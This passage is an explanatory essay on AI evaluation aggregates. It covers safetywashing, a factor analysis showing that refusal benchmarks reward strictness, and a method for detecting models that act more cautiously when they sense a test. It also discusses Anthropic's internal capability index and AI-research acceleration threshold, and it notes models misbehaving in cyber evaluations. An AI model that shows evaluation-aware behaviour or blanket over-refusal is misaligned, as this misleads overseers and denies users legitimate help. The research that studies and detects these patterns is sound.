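An aggregate of safety benchmarks can still reflect general capability, even though it pools tests of harmful behaviour instead of tests of skill. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues summarised each model's general capability in one score and measured how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

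In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined whether safety benchmarks agree with one another. They collected answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

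| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard, the reversed benchmark, is the hardest to combine with the others in an average. Models score well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The average correlation across all eight benchmarks was 0.10, compared with 0.79 for the capability benchmarks in Zhu's data.

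Averaging benchmark scores can rank a model that refuses everything above a more discerning one. In an invented example, the model that refuses everything scores 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 66.7%. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones averages 65%. Giving equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones changes the scores to 50% for the first model and 67.5% for the second.

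Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the three refusal benchmarks much more consistent. With 25 questions chosen to suit each model, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed composite measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would come first. Developers should not maximise it, even though it is statistically coherent.

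The number of factors is less certain than the main result. Some statistical criteria favoured three and others two, so the researchers are confident only that there are at least two. They also describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated concepts. Even so, the names may overstate what the factors mean, because the three groups match the scoring methods exactly. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only benchmarks scored by matching phrases, form one group, and Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, is grouped with TruthfulQA instead of the other refusal tests. Rescoring every answer with the same judge would show how much of the pattern comes from the scoring.

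The factor analysis included no capability benchmarks, so it can't show whether any of the three factors partly reflects general capability, which the 2024 study gives reason to suspect. Refusal strictness seems the least likely to, since even a very weak model can refuse everything.

A safety score can also be too high if a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of normal models, this check caught 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase made it cautious. The check caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious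 throughout, because the answers then looked like those of a safer model. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% in all three cases. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

### Anthropic's internal version of the index

Developers use aggregates to watch for risks from rapid progress as well as from particular skills. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's tests and risks.

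The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, applies Epoch's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few benchmarks and models link the two sets of results, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with public ECI values. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its estimate less certain.

Anthropic wants to know whether AI is speeding up the development of more AI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, sets a threshold that a model can cross in two ways:

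- It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- The pace of AI progress could increase dramatically, probably because AI had automated the research.

The AECI is mainly relevant to the pace of progress. Anthropic takes the two-line test from Ho and colleagues, applies it to its own best models, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the point where the slope changed. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace caused by AI, so judging by the ratio alone, the model could have been just below that threshold or far above it.

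Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused such a doubling. The researchers behind the main advances told Anthropic in interviews that the advances came from human work, but it couldn't publish the details. It also pointed out that the slope leading up to Mythos Preview reflects the help of earlier models, not of Mythos Preview. Several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own looked less impressive once staff checked them.

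The company's last argument used its technical staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks overall progress sped up by much less, partly because testing new ideas still takes computing power. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would increase it by only about 30%. METR, which tested a later model for Anthropic, suspects the fourfold figure was too high.

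*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on LessWrong, raised the possibility that the jump was the start of a faster trend. By September, Anthropic thought it was a one-off gain that had raised the trend line without making it permanently steeper. The later scores fit this interpretation, but there are few of them and their intervals overlap. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and tentatively concluded that the model's capabilities alone weren't enough to accelerate AI research drastically, although one result was consistent with above-trend gains in some relevant skills. Even a confirmed doubling would cross the threshold only if AI had caused it, and the index can't be used to determine the cause.

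### How much the index counts

The AECI has only a supporting role in Anthropic's decisions. In its system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives the most weight to its staff's experience that the models don't come close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The evidence for Mythos Preview included a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools.

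In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objects that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". The criticism is fair because outsiders can't check what employees noticed in their daily work. But the company's automated research tasks have a problem too. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them, and the ones it beat can no longer show that a model falls short. The AECI can still move after individual tests saturate, as long as Anthropic adds harder ones.

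Anthropic has also built CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose real problems that the company's engineers once solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%. CoBench is more clearly connected to the decision than the AECI is, because no AECI value corresponds to replacing a researcher. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although its AECI is slightly higher.

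The comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 shows most clearly why the number can't settle questions of risk.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AECI published in July 2026 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) |
| AECI published in September 2026 | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 132 | 99 |

The AECI doesn't distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be weaker in cyber and less capable of helping to develop new biological weapons. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. The difference appeared in a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and another delivered none because it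 got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very little evidence, but the project was closer to the actual concern than short, well-defined questions are.

Risk can also change while capability stays almost the same. In July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misaligned actions as very low. By September it had raised the rating to low because its models had misbehaved during cyber evaluations, although Mythos 5.1 was only about one AECI point above Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines this kind of risk through arguments about what could go wrong, how likely monitoring is to catch it and whether safeguards would limit the damage. More benchmarks of skill would not estimate any of these.

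The index is still useful as an alarm because it covers many skills and might reveal a broad acceleration that nobody had designed a test to find. A jump should prompt the company to investigate, but a steady trend doesn't rule out danger, since a model can become much better at one hazardous task without changing the index much.

Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as the greatest source of uncertainty in its index. To estimate the effect of that choice, the company refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and publishes the range containing 95% of the results. These ranges are probably too narrow. For a plain average, removing a random fifth of the benchmarks changes the result only about half as much as drawing a new set. The range for Mythos 5.1, from 158.2 to 169.0, is already wider than the differences between Anthropic's recent models.

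Outsiders can rerun the method on public scores but can't reproduce the AECI itself. They have to trust a company that would face pressure to slow down or add safeguards if it reported a dangerous acceleration. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, access to the model, and an interview with a staff member. With the same scores for earlier models, an outside evaluator could choose its own set of benchmarks and check whether the trend still looks steady.
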